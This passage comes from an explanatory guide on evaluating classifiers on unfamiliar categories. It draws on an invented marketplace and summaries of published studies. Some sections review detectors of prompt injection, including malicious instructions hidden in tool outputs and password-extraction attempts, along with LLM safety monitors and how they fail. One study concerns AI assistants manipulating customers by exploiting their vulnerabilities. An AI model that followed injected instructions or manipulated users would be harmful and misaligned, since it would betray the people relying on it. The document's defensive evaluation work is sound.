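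The versions also failed on different categories. InjecAgent is a collection of malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools. The version based on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of them without training on that collection, while the one based on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none and one of the versions based on the 70-billion-parameter model caught 28.7%. One classifier's result on an unfamiliar category is therefore weak evidence of how another would do on it, even if the two were equally good on familiar cases.

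The 8.4-point figure is less certain partly because a separately retrained classifier scored each held-out dataset, while the overall AUC ranks all the texts together. A malicious text scored by one classifier is therefore compared with an innocent text scored by another, which may give higher scores in general. This could lower the AUC even if each classifier ranked its own dataset well. Ranking within a dataset avoids the problem but is possible only for the six that contain both kinds of text. On those six, the AUC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA, a collection of documents with hidden instructions, to 0.994 on safeguard.

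Second, most of the datasets, as noted earlier, are purely malicious or purely innocent. In an ordinary split, a classifier that recognises such a dataset already knows the answer, which may make the ordinary score unusually flattering. To check this, Fomin compared the two tests on five of the mixed datasets alone and still found an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points. (He gives a figure of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, but this doesn't fit his main results. The classifier got 63.1% of BIPIA right, so the gap there can't have exceeded 37 points, and adding it to the others can't have produced an average of 41.)

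### Shortcuts, and seven remedies that failed

The classifier may have learned shortcuts, so Fomin looked for them directly. The raw internal numbers are hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated concepts, so he used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts them into 131,072 features, of which only about 47 are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept, such as the formatting of an email.

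He then trained a classifier on these features and checked which of them lost their importance when a dataset disappeared from training. If *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* with all the datasets in training, and *w*ⱼ,₋ᵢ is its weight without dataset *i*, the feature's retention is

*r*ⱼ = the smallest value of *w*ⱼ,₋ᵢ / *w*ⱼ over all datasets *i*.

A retention near 1 means the classifier relied on the feature about equally no matter which dataset was left out. A negative retention means that, without some dataset, the classifier treated the feature as evidence for the opposite answer. He counted any feature with a retention below 0.5 as a shortcut.

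By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) were for Gemma-3-27B. The cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the Llama share would be 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active about as often in innocent texts as in malicious ones, so a simple check might have caught them. The other six looked like real signs of malice, including one that kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out.

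Some of these features may not be shortcuts. Six of the 14 depended on Mosscap, the dataset that supplied nearly all the examples of people trying to extract a secret password from a chatbot. Even a feature that reliably marks such attempts would lose its weight without Mosscap, because the classifier would have almost no examples to learn it from. Low retention can therefore mean that a feature is a false clue, or that it is a real one that only one dataset covers.

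It is also unclear how much the shortcuts matter. When Fomin removed all 14, the average AUC on the mixed datasets fell by 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried much the same information. So he doesn't claim that shortcuts caused the gap.

He also tried seven standard remedies, the first six on the Llama model and the last on the Gemma model.

| Remedy | Change in the overall held-out score (points) |
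|---|---|
| Train the classifier to hide which dataset a text came from | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the data that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give each text a weight inversely proportional to its dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Do the same with the square root of the size | −0.5 |
| Give the attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and innocent texts within each dataset | 0.0 |
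| Delete the 22 shortcuts | +0.7 |

None of these methods came close to closing the gap. The second method's failure is the most informative. Removing the directions that identify a dataset was expected to force the classifier to rely on signs of malice. The held-out score rose by 21.4 points on one collection of emails with hidden instructions, but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. This suggests that the directions that identify a text's source partly overlap with those that indicate its purpose, so removing information about the source also removes some about the purpose. Fomin tuned these methods only to a reasonable extent, and a better version of the first might do more.

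The marketplace could have the same problem. If its classifier relied on the grey backgrounds in one wholesaler's photos, staff could replace every background with white, but the classifier might then rely on the wholesaler's lighting, camera angle or stock phrases instead. Staff would have to repeat the held-out test to find out whether the change had worked.

### A small drop on unfamiliar websites

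*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller drop. Its classifier, PolicyGuard-4B, reads a written policy and a list of a web agent's actions, then decides whether the actions broke the policy. A web agent is a program that uses websites on someone's behalf, and a policy might ban it from submitting forms with mandatory fields left blank.

The researchers collected about 60,000 such pairs from five domains: a map, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. They trained the classifier on four domains at a time and tested it on the fifth. The last column below comes from their main test, in which the classifier trained on all five.

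| Domain left out | Accuracy on the other four | Accuracy on the domain left out | Accuracy on that domain in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 93.6% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Forum (Reddit) | 93.3% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Shop administration | 92.8% | 90.8% | – |
| Code hosting (GitLab) | 93.1% | 91.2% | 91.1% |
| Shop | 93.6% | 91.7% | 89.8% |
| All five | 93.3% | 90.8% | 90.1% |

The average drop from 93.3% to 90.8% compares accuracy on different domains. The last column allows a comparison within the same domain, and there the drop nearly disappears except on the map, where it is 3.8 points. The classifier seems to have done better on the shop without training on shops. That is hard to believe, so the main test and the held-out test probably differed in difficulty. In the main test, no list of actions could appear in both the training and test data. Wen and colleagues don't say whether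 the same was true of the four training domains in the held-out experiment, so repeated lists may have raised the 93.3%.

These accuracies also don't distinguish missed violations from false alarms. In the main test, the classifier made 1,091 errors in 12,000 cases, and about 90% of them were missed violations. If 42% of the test cases were violations, as in the whole benchmark, recall was about 81% and the false positive rate about 1.5%. The paper doesn't break down the errors for the held-out domains, so an operator can't tell whether the extra errors there were missed violations or false alarms.

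The main doubt concerns the origin of the data. A single agent, ScribeAgent, produced all 733 lists of actions on a standard set of test websites. The researchers then rewrote every list as numbered steps with a fixed set of verbs, such as click, scroll and submit. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, drafted two or three policies for each list, and another OpenAI model labelled most of the pairs, imitating human annotators. Every input to the classifier followed the same template. When the researchers left out the map, they removed map pages from training but kept the same agent, policy writer, labeller and layout.

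Wen and colleagues reply that a classifier which relied on domain-specific templates would have done much worse on a domain it hadn't trained on. That is a fair answer for patterns found in only one domain, but it doesn't cover patterns common to all five, just as holding out furniture can't reveal that the marketplace's classifier relies on account age in every category. For example, if the labelling model tended to misjudge a certain kind of policy, the classifier could learn the same mistake and still score well in every domain. People who relabelled 287 of the pairs agreed with the benchmark's labels 89.8% of the time. The classifier agreed with those labels about as often on domains it had never trained on, so its score may partly measure how well it predicts the labelling model's judgement.

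The drop was also small for more encouraging reasons. The policy is part of the input, so the classifier receives any new rule along with the case. A marketplace classifier trained only on listings and past decisions has no such help with pharmacy law. The task also seems to require little knowledge of particular websites. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, general language models not trained on the benchmark, were right on 89.6% and 90.5% of the cases in the main test. PolicyGuard-4B started from a smaller model that was right on only 69%. Training probably taught it to compare a policy with a list of actions, and that skill applies to map sites as well as shopping sites.

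In the same study, existing safety classifiers, which developers had trained to detect harmful content, did much worse on the policy task. Meta's Llama Guard 3 had an accuracy of 42.5%, almost exactly what it would get by flagging every case, since 42.4% of the pairs are violations. Llama Guard 2 had an accuracy of 57.5%, about what it would get by flagging nothing. Yet Llama Guard 3 caught nearly all openly harmful requests in Fomin's tests. A company might want to block both harmful content and policy violations, so a buyer could easily see the second task as an extension of the first. A direct test on a few hundred cases would have shown that the classifier was useless for detecting policy violations.

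### What makes a case unfamiliar

A change of subject may reduce a detector's performance less than a change in how people break the rule. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested detectors for AI assistants that exploit a customer's vulnerabilities. When the researchers left one of 12 subject domains out of training, their main detector still had an AUC of 0.884, within the range of 0.881 to 0.920 that it achieved when they varied the assistants' instructions. In another test, leaving out a style of manipulation lowered performance by 13.6 points for a covert style and 19.8 points for a style presented as plain facts, compared with training on that style.

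The marketplace's categories are subjects, so leaving one out may produce the smaller kind of drop. Sellers of forbidden toys and forbidden furniture might make the same exaggerated promises, which the classifier could recognise in either category. A counterfeiter of heart pills might copy a lawful pharmacy's listing word for word. If nobody in the six existing categories does this, none of the six held-out scores can measure how well the classifier would detect it. Staff who know how medicine sellers cheat should therefore check whether each method already occurs in the test. If a method occurs in several categories, the marketplace can hold out all its examples at once, as if the method were a category.

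Training on similar material can also make up for a missing category. When Fomin held out whole categories instead of single datasets, the overall AUC fell by another 2.8 points, to about 0.884, which widened the gap from the ordinary split from 8.4 points to about 11. Results for most attack categories barely changed, but recall on openly harmful requests fell by more than a third. He also treated innocent text as a category and held out all five purely innocent datasets together. The false positive rate on them rose from 5.8% to 9.5%, even though the mixed datasets still supplied some innocent examples.

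The size of the drop can depend on which categories are paired. *LOKI* describes a simple method for finding scam websites that was tested before its model was built. The method took the 20 words or phrases most strongly associated with scams in one category, such as "cheap" or "free" for shopping, and looked at searches in other categories that contained them. Medical searches containing medical phrases returned 23% scam sites on average. The share was 21% with phrases from cryptocurrency searches, but only 14% with phrases from dating and gambling. For cryptocurrency searches, phrases from medicine or pets worked as well as the category's own. The drop therefore ranged from zero to nine percentage points across these pairs, a variation that an average over all pairs would have hidden.

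Even within one category, cases can become unfamiliar over time. *AURA* (2026), a study of a phishing detector, reports an F1 of 0.986 on emails like those in training and of 0.944 and 0.950 on two outside collections. In the second collection, which covers eleven years, F1 was 0.979 for 2017 but between 0.925 and 0.939 for each year from 2022 to 2025, and it was lowest in 2025. The study suggests that recent phishing uses more web domains that look legitimate and is written with help from language models. An operator who looked only at the overall 0.950 would overestimate how well the detector will do on next year's emails.

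The outside collection may also be easier to classify than real mail. Its innocent messages come from Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, whereas its phishing messages date from 2015 onwards, so a detector could separate the two partly by their age or business jargon. *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models* (2026), which examines six public email collections, including Enron's, describes three ways in which phishing detectors fail. They learn artefacts like these, they transfer poorly to a new collection, and they fail when the share of phishing changes. A small drop between collections is therefore no evidence that a detector would recognise a new type of scam in a real inbox.

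### How much variety remains in training

A classifier's score on held-out categories also depends on how many other categories it trained on. *UniGADD* (2026) tests this with a detector of deepfakes, which are fake images or recordings made by generator programs. The researchers withheld 3 to 13 generators from training and averaged the results over ten random selections for each number. Accuracy was 92.5% on familiar generators and 83.6% on unfamiliar ones, a gap of about nine points.

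As the number of generators withheld from training rose from 3 to 13, accuracy on the unfamiliar ones fell by 15.1 points, while an older detector's accuracy fell by 30.9 points. Training on many generators evidently helps with new ones, and it helps some methods more than others. But withholding 13 generators also removed nearly 80% of the training data, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from having fewer generators and how much from having fewer images. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to keep the number of training images constant while changing the number of generators.

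The marketplace could run that comparison on its own data by training one classifier on 10,000 listings from two categories and another on 10,000 from five, then testing both on supplements. If recall was 45% for the first and 62% for the second (invented figures), more variety would probably help with medicines too, and it might be worth paying to add a seventh category, such as pet medicines, before the extension. If recall was about the same for both, the marketplace would be better off spending the money on labelled medicine listings.

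Training on more varied data can even make a system score higher on an unfamiliar category than on a familiar one. *FuseChain* (2026) describes a detector of software supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with code that other programs rely on. Under the usual procedure, each of seven attack scenarios had its own model, and the average AUC was only 0.616. When the researchers trained on six scenarios and tested on the seventh, the AUC and three other measures rose.

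This result doesn't mean that unfamiliar attacks are easier to detect. The researchers warn that they selected models by different criteria in the two tests, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Training on six scenarios may also give a model more to learn from than training on one. A fair test of how much unfamiliarity lowers scores would compare two models with equally large training sets, only one of which includes the tested scenario.

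### Drops in different units

Even when two studies test similar things, the size of the drop depends on the measure they use. As an invented example, suppose the marketplace's recall is 90% on an ordinary split and 62% on held-out supplements, while its false positive rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2%. If 5% of listings break the rules, accuracy falls only from 98.6% to 97.0%. The marketplace could truthfully report a drop of 28 points in recall or 1.6 points in accuracy. Wen and colleagues' drop of 2.5 points is in accuracy, so readers can't compare it with the marketplace's 28-point drop without the underlying recall figures.

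A small drop is reassuring only if accuracy on familiar cases was good enough to begin with, because the operator has to deal with the final error rate. Fomin's classifier was right on 99.5% of Mosscap cases when Mosscap was in its training data and 79.4% when it was not. On deepset, the drop was much smaller, from 80.2% to 77.7%, but the classifier still ended up slightly less accurate than on Mosscap.

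*LOKI* gives no figure for the drop because its researchers never tested the model on familiar categories. For each held-out category, they measured the share of scam sites in the results of the model's 20 top-ranked search queries.

| Held-out category | Model's queries | Best simple rule | Best possible queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and fashion | 12% | 12% | 19% |
| Cryptocurrency and money | 20% | 10% | 23% |
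| Dating and gambling | 24% | 18% | 28% |
| Medical and pharmacy | 30% | 24% | 39% |
| Pets | 22% | 19% | 27% |

The simple rules pick queries by features such as length, competition among advertisers or the presence of certain words. The table shows the best rule for each category, which the researchers could identify only because they already had results from that category. Without that advantage, the model still did better than the best rule in four of the five categories and tied with it in shopping. It came closest to the best possible queries in cryptocurrency, where it achieved 87% of their result.

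These comparisons are more useful than the raw shares, but they all rely on the researchers' own classifier to identify scam sites. When the researchers later searched the web with the model's queries, the classifier flagged 52,493 sites. About 38% of those scored 85 or more on ScamAdviser, a website-rating service, and earlier researchers had treated such scores as a sign of a legitimate site. The classifier could still be right about many of these sites, because ScamAdviser may be slow to detect new scams. But if the classifier makes more mistakes in some categories than in others, part of the difference between the rows above could come from the classifier rather than the model.

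The marketplace therefore shouldn't subtract an average published drop from its own ordinary score. If its classifier has a recall of 90% on familiar categories, published drops of 2.5 and 25 points in accuracy and 8.4 points in AUC don't support a forecast of, say, 80% on medicines. The published studies are more useful for designing its test. They suggest leaving out whole methods of cheating as well as product types, checking lawful listings as carefully as forbidden ones, and looking for a common origin if the drop seems surprisingly small.

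### The results side by side

The studies differ in what they held out and what they measured, so the rows below do not rank the systems. A dash means there is no suitable figure for the comparison.

| Study | What the researchers held out | Ordinary score | Held-out score | Worst held-out result | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin, by dataset | One of 17 datasets | AUC 0.996 | AUC 0.912 | 42.8% recall on HarmBench | The AUC pools scores from different classifiers |
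| Fomin, by category | One attack category, or all purely innocent datasets | AUC 0.996 | AUC about 0.884 | 44.6% recall on harmful requests | Same as above, and the categories differ in size |
| Wen and colleagues | One of five web domains | 93.3% accuracy | 90.8% accuracy | 90.2% accuracy on the map | All domains share one agent, policy writer and labeller |
| *LOKI* | One of five scam categories | – | 12% to 30% scam sites | 12% in shopping | Measures the yield of searches, not correct decisions |
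| *AURA* | Two outside email collections | F1 0.986 | F1 0.944 and 0.950 | F1 0.925 on emails from 2025, in one collection | New collections, not new types of scam |
| *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* | One style of manipulation | About 95% and 99.6% | 81.7% and 79.8% | 79.8% on plain facts | Styles, not subjects |
| *UniGADD* | 3 to 13 image generators | 92.5% accuracy | 83.6% accuracy | – | The amount of training data also changes |
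| *FuseChain* | One of seven attack scenarios | AUC 0.616 | Higher than 0.616 | – | Different rules for choosing the model |

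## What to do when the system fails on the new category

Suppose the marketplace's pharmacists have labelled 200 forbidden and 500 lawful medicine listings, and the classifier catches only 55% of the forbidden ones, when the written claim required at least 80% (invented figures). The marketplace could move the threshold, which takes an afternoon, spend months collecting labels, or leave medicines to human moderators. Any repair changes the system, so the old results no longer apply. The repaired system therefore needs a new test, on cases that nobody used to make the repair.

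### Moving the threshold and recalibrating

A classifier may give all medicine listings low scores but still rank the forbidden ones above the lawful ones, or it may rank them badly. These two problems can look the same at the current threshold of 0.8.

| Invented figures for medicines | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at a threshold of 0.8 | 55% | 55% |
| False positive rate at 0.8 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
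| Recall when the false positive rate is 2% | 86% | 61% |
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.80 |

Classifier A needs only a lower threshold. Lowering classifier B's threshold enough to catch 80% of forbidden medicines would also remove about half of the lawful ones, because classifier B scores the remaining listings more or less at random.

Recalibration tries to turn the scores back into honest probabilities. A common version fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to the labelled sample:

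logit(new score) = *a* + *b* × logit(old score).

If only the share of violations has changed, *b* is 1 and *a* is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of a violation changed. That factor was 4.75 in the earlier invented example, where violations rose from 5% to 20% of listings. Correcting every score this way leads to the same removals as lowering the threshold for the original scores from 0.8 to 0.46.

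As long as *b* is positive, recalibration changes neither the order of the listings nor the AUC. If a counterfeit scores 0.2 and an honest pharmacy's listing scores 0.6, any threshold that catches the counterfeit also removes the honest listing, both before and after recalibration.

When only the share of violations has changed, the marketplace may not need labels for individual medicines. According to *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023), the best correction applies the calibration curve from the old cases and then adjusts for the new share. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) suggests estimating the new share from outside sources, such as medical records when the cases are patients. Another method estimates it from the scores alone by correcting them for a guessed share, using the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeating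 until the guess stops changing. According to *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), this method makes no correction to a sample whose share hasn't changed if the scores were calibrated on the old data. If they weren't, it can estimate a change in the share when none has happened.

But medicines probably differ in more than the share of violations. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) notes that a calibration curve from one dataset may not fit another, and suggests labelling a second sample from the target to see what has stayed the same. The marketplace can use its 700 labels for this, but they are too few to set a threshold very precisely. If the system wrongly flags ten of the 500 lawful listings, the measured false positive rate is 2%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. The marketplace should check the new threshold on fresh medicine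 listings and apply it only to medicines, so that the old categories don't change.

### Labelling medicines and retraining

If the ranking is wrong, the most direct repair is to train the classifier on labelled medicine listings. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared networks trained on other domains with networks trained on the target domain, which gives an idea of how much target data can add. They trained the networks to recognise actions in videos, faults in motors, and favourable or unfavourable opinions.

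| Accuracy on the target domain | Ordinary training on other domains | Best specialised method, trained on other domains | Trained on the target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in an unfamiliar kitchen | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals or cartoon figures | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Opinions in an unfamiliar collection of videos | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

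The action results are for networks that used both pictures and sound. Training with target data raised average results by 10 to 30 points over ordinary training, but in one of the three kitchens the figure rose only from 57.5% to 60.2%. Most errors there evidently came from the difficulty of the task, which more labels would not have reduced.

The marketplace can plot a learning curve to decide how many labels to buy. It retrains the classifier on growing numbers of medicine listings and tests each version on the same separate set, with the threshold set for a 2% false positive rate.

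| Medicine labels in training (invented figures) | Recall | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 66% | – |
| 500 | 75% | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 81% | 6 points |
| 2,000 | 85% | 4 points |

Each doubling gains about two thirds as much as the one before. Such a curve has the formula

share missed = *m* + *k* / *n*ᶜ,

where *n* is the number of labels and *m* is the share that the classifier would still miss with unlimited labels. Here *m* is about 7% and *c* about 0.58. The next 2,000 labels would raise recall by some 2.7 points. If sellers post 500 forbidden medicines a month, the system would catch about 13 more of them, and the marketplace can weigh that against the pharmacists' fees.

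Developers shouldn't stop at 1,000 labels just because the measured recall of 81% is above the minimum. With 200 forbidden listings in the test, the true recall could still be 75%. If recall stops rising at 70% as labels are added, more labels are a waste of money. The rule may depend on something the listing doesn't show, such as whether the seller has a pharmacy licence, in which case developers have to add a licence check to the classifier's inputs.

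Earlier training on other categories can reduce the number of labels needed for a new one. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety classifier that Meta built from the language model Llama 2. The researchers trained it further on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot conversations labelled under different rules. With 20% of the data, it did about as well as plain Llama 2 trained on all of it. Both sets of rules concerned harmful conversations, so an operator moving to a more distant category should expect a smaller reduction.

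Retraining can also change decisions about toys and cosmetics, so the retest has to cover the old categories as well as new medicine listings, preferably from sellers who weren't in the training labels.

### Adding more varied source categories

If the marketplace can't get labeled medicine examples, or expects to add many categories, it can train on more varied data instead. The *UniGADD* results on fake images suggest, though not conclusively, that more varied training data helps.

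Training on more categories may not improve results on every new category, because ordinary training minimises the average error. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) illustrates this with two rules. One is wrong on 30% of cases in every domain. The other makes no errors in half the domains and is wrong on 50% of cases in the rest. Ordinary training chooses the second rule because its average error is only 25%, even though it is useless in half the domains. The marketplace can reduce this risk by choosing settings based on the error in the worst held-out category instead of the average error.

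The choice of category also matters, because pet medicines would add dosages and licensed sellers to the training data and garden chairs would not. But each new category needs its own rule and trained labellers, and if the marketplace is extending only to human medicines, a labelled listing for one of those is almost certainly more useful than one for a pet medicine. To find out whether the added category helped, the marketplace has to repeat the held-out category test with the same total number of training cases as before.

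### Training methods built for new domains

Researchers have been developing training methods for unfamiliar domains since at least 2011. Ordinary training pools the data from all the domains, and specialised methods add a further aim. CORAL trains the network so that its internal numbers have similar averages and correlations in every domain, while Group DRO gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors.

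In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared methods for training models to work on unfamiliar domains, giving each method the same number of tuning trials. They built DomainBed, a test suite of seven image collections, and held out one domain at a time for testing. In the first version of the study, which involved training 45,900 networks, ordinary training reached 85.7% accuracy on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, compared with 84.5% for the best previously published result. The final version covered fourteen methods, and they found that none beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

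Papers on some later methods report larger gains. In a PACS comparison in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training scored 83.8% and the SAGM method 86.4%, while two older methods scored below 82%. But ordinary training had already reached 85.7% in 2020, and against that baseline SAGM's lead would shrink from 2.6 points to 0.7. *ERM++* (2023) reports that better use of the training data, better model selection and other refinements improved ordinary training's results by over 5%. Combining several networks also helps. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that such combinations generally do better than the specialised methods, but its comparison figures come from combining 18 networks.

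The gain may also depend on how much of the network the developers retrain. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) presents a method that raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 4.2 points on three image collections when most of the network stayed fixed. When the researchers retrained the whole network and held out photographs, the method scored 95.0% and ordinary training scored 95.1%. They suggest that photographs left little room for improvement because the network's pretraining data consisted of similar pictures.

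Pretraining can matter more than the method. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) reports that a general image model with no training on the PACS benchmark classified 97.0% of its pictures correctly. The best result for a model trained on the benchmark was 97.2%.

Dong and colleagues call the gains from recent specialised methods marginal. That seems too harsh for the motors, where the best method gained eight points. But it is hard for an operator to choose the right method in advance, because the one that did best in the kitchens did worse than ordinary training on the motors. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried on malicious instructions came close to closing the gap.

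Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, explain why ordinary training is so hard to beat on these benchmarks. The right label for a dog is "dog" in both a photograph and a sketch, so one rule fits every domain. They prove that when the right answer depends on the domain, a classifier without information about the domain can't be the best possible one. If 4% of listings offered the opened packs described earlier, half of them toys and half antibiotics, a classifier that doesn't know the category would get 2% of all listings wrong. One that knows the category and its rule could get them all right.

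The marketplace should tune ordinary training properly before trying more elaborate methods. Choosing among methods by their held-out scores is a form of tuning, so the final test needs medicine labels, or labels from another category that played no part in the choice.

### Giving the rule to a language model

Another option is to use a model that takes the new category's rule as input. Llama Guard receives a list of forbidden categories with each conversation, and an operator can replace the list without retraining the model. Inan and colleagues tested this on 1,680 texts labelled under OpenAI's rules, measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Replacing Llama Guard's own categories with OpenAI's raised the area from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding two to four examples per category to the prompt raised it more, to 0.872, slightly above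 the 0.856 of OpenAI's own moderation tool.

Newer models reason about a written policy before they answer. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as right only if it was right for every policy. The larger model was right in 46.3% of cases and the smaller in 43.6%, compared with 32.5% for the general model on which the larger one is based. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for nuanced subjects where developers have too few labelled cases and speed matters less than quality. With medicines, the marketplace is in roughly that position. But OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

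*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested similar models on 1,000 machine-written conversations, each with policies at three levels of difficulty. A model had to name exactly the rules the conversation broke.

| Exact matches | Rules per policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
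| Exceptions and conditions added | 29 | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Rules rewritten with fictional concepts | 33 | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

These figures look worse than they are, because a single error spoils the whole answer. If errors on different rules were independent, an exact match in 54.0% of cases with 16 rules would mean that GPT-5.5 judged about 96% of rules correctly. So would 35.3% with 29 rules, which suggests that its first drop came mostly from the longer policies. For the fictional concepts, the equivalent figure is about 94%. (Real errors tend to occur together, so this is only a rough guide.)

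The wording of the question greatly affected the smaller model's performance. The marketplace should ask about one medicine rule at a time, together with any exceptions to that rule, even though this takes more computing. It should also include awkward wording in its test. Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched keywords without checking who had made a claim or whether the text denied it, so "does not cure cancer" could count as a claim to cure cancer.

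An operator might also train the model on its existing categories to try to improve its judgement on new ones. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, found that training on one classification task partly carried over to adjacent ones, but also made the models follow the written rule less closely. In an example of what they call "overflowing", a model trained on conversations about cyberattacks also flagged chemical harms and misinformation, even though its prompt covered only cyberattacks.

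They call another failure "sticking". They gave a trained model conversations like those in its training data, but asked whether the user was French. The model still answered "yes" for the harmful conversations, although it had answered correctly before training. Both failures resemble shortcuts. The prompt never changed during training, so a model could do well by recognising harmful conversations and ignoring the question.

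Further training on general instructions largely corrected both problems and only slightly reduced performance on the original task. The experiments covered few tasks and mostly one family of models, and the harmful conversations were synthetic, so other models may behave differently. Still, sticking is a particular danger for medicines because they resemble supplements, and a model trained on supplement decisions could keep applying the supplement rule even when given the medicine rule.

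To check for this, marketplace staff can collect listings that the supplement rule allows and the medicine rule forbids, and run each one under both rules. If the answers don't change, the model isn't using the rule. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) does something similar on a larger scale, training an image classifier on one safety policy and testing it on others. The questions in *Shieldstral* about neighbouring rules are also a useful example. Staff will probably rewrite the prompt several times to improve the results. This is a form of tuning, so the final wording needs a direct test on fresh medicine listings.

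Speed is the other limitation. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its slower internal model should examine. If the marketplace used its existing classifier for this first step, forbidden medicines with low scores would never reach the language model, which can read the rule. The marketplace should send every medicine listing to the language model until it has a first-stage classifier that works on medicines.

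### Passing doubtful cases to people

A system can abstain from deciding a case and leave the listing to a person. If *p* is the probability that a listing breaks the rules, the expected harm of removing it is (1 − *p*) times the harm of a wrongful removal, and the expected harm of leaving it up is *p* times the harm of a missed violation. A review is worthwhile when both expected harms exceed the cost of the review.

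Suppose a wrongful removal counts as a loss of 1, a missed counterfeit as 9 and a review as 0.3 (invented figures). The system should then approve listings whose probability of being counterfeit is below about 0.03, remove those above 0.7 and send the rest to a pharmacist. This assumes that the pharmacist is always right and that the system's scores are calibrated probabilities.

The assumption about the scores is the weak point, because a rule based on confidence would have let through most of the errors in the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues. The marketplace therefore also needs a rule based on unfamiliarity. It could reuse the nearest-neighbour distances from its category grading and send a listing to a person if the listing's distance is greater than that of 99% of familiar listings.

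On the first day of an extension, such a rule might send nearly every medicine listing to the pharmacists. That would be the right result, but people would still be doing the work. The pharmacists' decisions supply labels for retraining, and the share of listings they review should fall as those labels accumulate. They should also check a random sample of the listings that the system decides alone. Otherwise nobody will notice its confident mistakes, and the new training data will contain only doubtful cases.

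A training method that raises accuracy can make abstention work less well. Dong and colleagues tested how well networks detect their own errors and unfamiliar inputs. They report that some specialised methods made the networks less trustworthy even as accuracy improved. An operator that changes its training method should therefore retest its abstention rule.

The retest has to cover the system and the reviewers together. As an invented example, suppose that, of 200 forbidden medicines, the system removes 90, passes 80 to pharmacists and approves 30. If the pharmacists catch 72 of their 80, the combined recall is 162 of 200, or 81%. The 30 approved listings go on sale without human review. The retest should also reflect the pharmacists' workload. In the same example, if sellers post 50,000 medicine listings a month and the system passes on 30% of them, reviewing each for two minutes takes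 500 hours. A test that gave pharmacists ten minutes per listing would overstate what they can catch in two.

### Leaving the category to people

The marketplace can also decide not to extend the system. That makes sense if its moderators catch more forbidden medicines at the same false positive rate, or if the system can't get the information the rule depends on. It also makes sense if violations are so rare that the marketplace can't find 14 forbidden listings, the minimum needed to test for 80% recall even if the system catches every one.

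If the marketplace doesn't extend the system to medicines, people must review every medicine listing or the marketplace must stop selling medicines. It may be able to extend the system to a narrower group, for instance plasters and thermometers but not drugs. It should choose that group for reasons that don't depend on the test scores, such as a simpler rule, because some of the good results in the failed test will be luck. It should then test the system on new listings from that group.

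Repeated repairs and retests make an inadequate system more likely to pass by chance. If such a system has a 5% chance of passing any one test, and the marketplace makes ten useless repairs with an independent retest after each, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. The marketplace should therefore decide in advance how many attempts it will allow, and keep the results of the failed ones.

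## Trials on live cases, and the record of three public systems

A repaired classifier that passes its retest has still been tested only on stored listings. These tend to be tidier than live ones, because sellers have finished editing them and staff may have filled in missing details. They are also older, and counterfeiters may have changed their wording since. A live trial runs the system on listings as they arrive, with the gaps, delays and mix of sellers it would face after an extension. It can also reveal reactions to the system that stored data can't, such as sellers reposting removed listings under a new name.

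A bad system can harm people during a live trial, so the marketplace should begin with a trial in which the system decides nothing, and then give it authority over real decisions in small steps.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system scores live cases but its output has no effect. Moderators decide every medicine listing as they did before, and the marketplace stores the system's score next to each decision. The moderators must not see the scores, because some would follow them, which would inflate the measured agreement between them and the system.

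Developers should freeze the system, including its threshold and the software that prepares its inputs, before the trial starts. The system also has to score each listing when it first appears. If it runs a day later, its inputs may include customer complaints that wouldn't be available for a real decision.

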